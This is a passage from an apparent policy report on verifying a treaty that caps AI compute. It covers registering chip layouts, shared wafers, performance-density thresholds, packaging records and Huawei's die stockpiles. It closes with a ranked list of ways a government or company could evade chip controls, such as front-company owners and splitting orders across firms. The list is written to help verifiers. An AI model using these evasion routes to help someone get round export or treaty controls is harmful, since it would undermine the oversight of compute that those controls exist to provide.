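The layers made by the first fab would still show the full transistor count and the complete memory arrays. Software should also be able to recognise many of the multipliers, because the connections inside a multiplier are short and mostly run in the lowest layers. The registration rules should require a layout with every layer, including those that another fab will add, and should count a wafer as production when it leaves the first fab. Otherwise each fab could report that it had made no finished chips.

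Wafers that carry several designs create a different accounting problem, because a dishonest customer could keep ordering "prototypes" on them and then put the chips to use. One of the 224-square-millimetre dies in the example could take up about a quarter of a shared mask. A lot of 25 wafers with 60 exposures each would produce 1,500 of these dies, enough for 375 four-die accelerators before losses. That is 23 times the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities. A wafer count wouldn't reveal this, but a separate entry and die count for each design on the mask would.

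A die can also extend beyond one copy of the mask pattern. Cerebras runs wires across the gaps between neighbouring copies and sells nearly a whole wafer as one processor. The verifier should therefore check the mask data for wires that cross the lines where a saw would normally cut, and calculate TPP for the piece of silicon the customer will receive.

### Countermeasures and their false alarms

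Counting transistors per package is simple, but it catches many products that have little to do with AI. AMD's largest "Genoa" server processor has about 90 billion transistors on 13 dies, three times the US limit. Its TPP is around 350 by a rough calculation, because most of its circuitry isn't for multiplying matrices. In the US system, AMD can clear it with a datasheet because AMD is an approved designer. A treaty verifier that didn't rely on trusted companies would have to check the layouts to clear it.

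If a tenth of 1,300 declarations a year were for designs that exceeded the package limit but were not accelerators, the verifier would have 130 such cases, which at two expert-weeks each would occupy about six full-time staff. The verifier could manage that workload, but a delay of several weeks would matter to a designer waiting for masks. Broad presumptions burden industry more when there is no quick way to rebut them, as with the smartphone, television and car chips that Morales describes.

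Most of these products would fall below the performance density threshold of 5.92. Genoa's density is below 0.3, and a phone processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 100 square millimetres has a density of 2.8. The verifier could therefore apply the threshold even to dies with a TPP below 1,600, which would catch the ten-piece accelerator. But it would also catch graphics chips such as the one in Nvidia's RTX 4060, an inexpensive gaming card, which has a TPP of about 970 on 159 square millimetres and so a density of 6.1. Flagged graphics chips would need an entry that counted their TPP but didn't otherwise restrict them.

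Designers could also be required to declare every interface that connects one die to another. These interfaces are fairly easy to find in a layout because their contacts are close together, often less than 0.06 millimetres apart, compared with more than 0.1 millimetres for ordinary contacts on a large chip. HBM interfaces have similarly close contacts, so software would have to tell the two apart. Designers would have to explain any undeclared interface, and any declared one that did not lead to a registered die.

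A chip can have an unused interface for innocent reasons. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, had an interface along one edge that no laptop used. The following year Apple joined two of these dies to make the M1 Ultra, with 114 billion transistors. A verifier in 2021 could have classified the M1 Max as if two were already joined, which would have been correct but revealed an unannounced product. It could also have classified the single die and required a new declaration before anyone combined two. The second approach is fairer to designers, but it works only if someone monitors the packaging.

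Packaging records would provide a check on how many dies go into each product. For each product, the packaging house would report the registration number of every die it contains, and the verifier would compare the totals with the foundry's shipments. If a company received 400,000 dies for a single-die network chip and the packaging house made only 100,000 packages, either 300,000 dies would be missing or each package would contain four, and an X-ray of one package would show which. This method would produce few false alarms about what a chip is for, but it would require many packaging houses to join the system and report on ordinary products too.

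Relying on packaging records also leaves a delay. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend units in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two dies each. If the other units had one die each, Huawei would need about 1.46 million dies in the year after TSMC stopped its deliveries. SMIC made some of them, but many came from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. Packaging records would have revealed that stock only as Huawei used it. The owner should therefore have to report its stock of bare dies from the day they leave the fab.

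### Which evasions could yield the most

The following list ranks evasion methods by how much each would likely yield before discovery, from most to least. It assumes that the fab has registered all its mask sets and that the verifier analyses each layout, but that inspectors check deliveries and packaging only occasionally.

1. A false owner could obtain the most, because the order can be as large as any commercial one and every technical check will pass. The 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei received would equal about 940,000 H100s at a TPP of 5,120 each, before packaging losses.
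2. Splitting an accelerator among several companies could also use ordinary production lines. Four orders of 1,500 wafers each could supply roughly 360,000 H100-sized processors if about 90 per cent of the dies worked. The scheme would need a cooperative packaging house and, for most designs, well over a million HBM stacks, so it would probably come to light sooner.
3. A false purpose could yield tens of thousands of H100-equivalents if the chip really is multipurpose. A buyer would need 100,000 RTX 4090s to equal about 33,000 H100s, and would get less from them in training. A specialised accelerator under a false label would yield little, since layout analysis should expose it before production.
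4. Hidden capability could match that if the verifier accepted a low clock speed for a popular chip. It ranks lower because the verifier can simply assume the higher speed, and because idle multipliers are visible at tape-out.
5. A deceptive revision would yield perhaps a few weeks' production, since each new mask set brings a new layout to analyse and a new sample chip to open.
6. Adding the wiring at a second fab requires two fabs to cooperate and leaves most of the multipliers visible at the first. It would be more useful for obscuring a small batch than for supplying a large data centre.
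7. Shared wafers would yield a few hundred accelerators per lot, and the other customers on the same masks might notice if prototype runs became unusually frequent.

A government could combine several of these methods, for example by having front companies order different pieces and a state-owned packaging house join them. Purchases of HBM would then be the best remaining evidence. There would be no such purchases if the accelerator kept its data in memory on the die, as Groq's first chip did. In that case, however, the registered layouts would show the large memory arrays.
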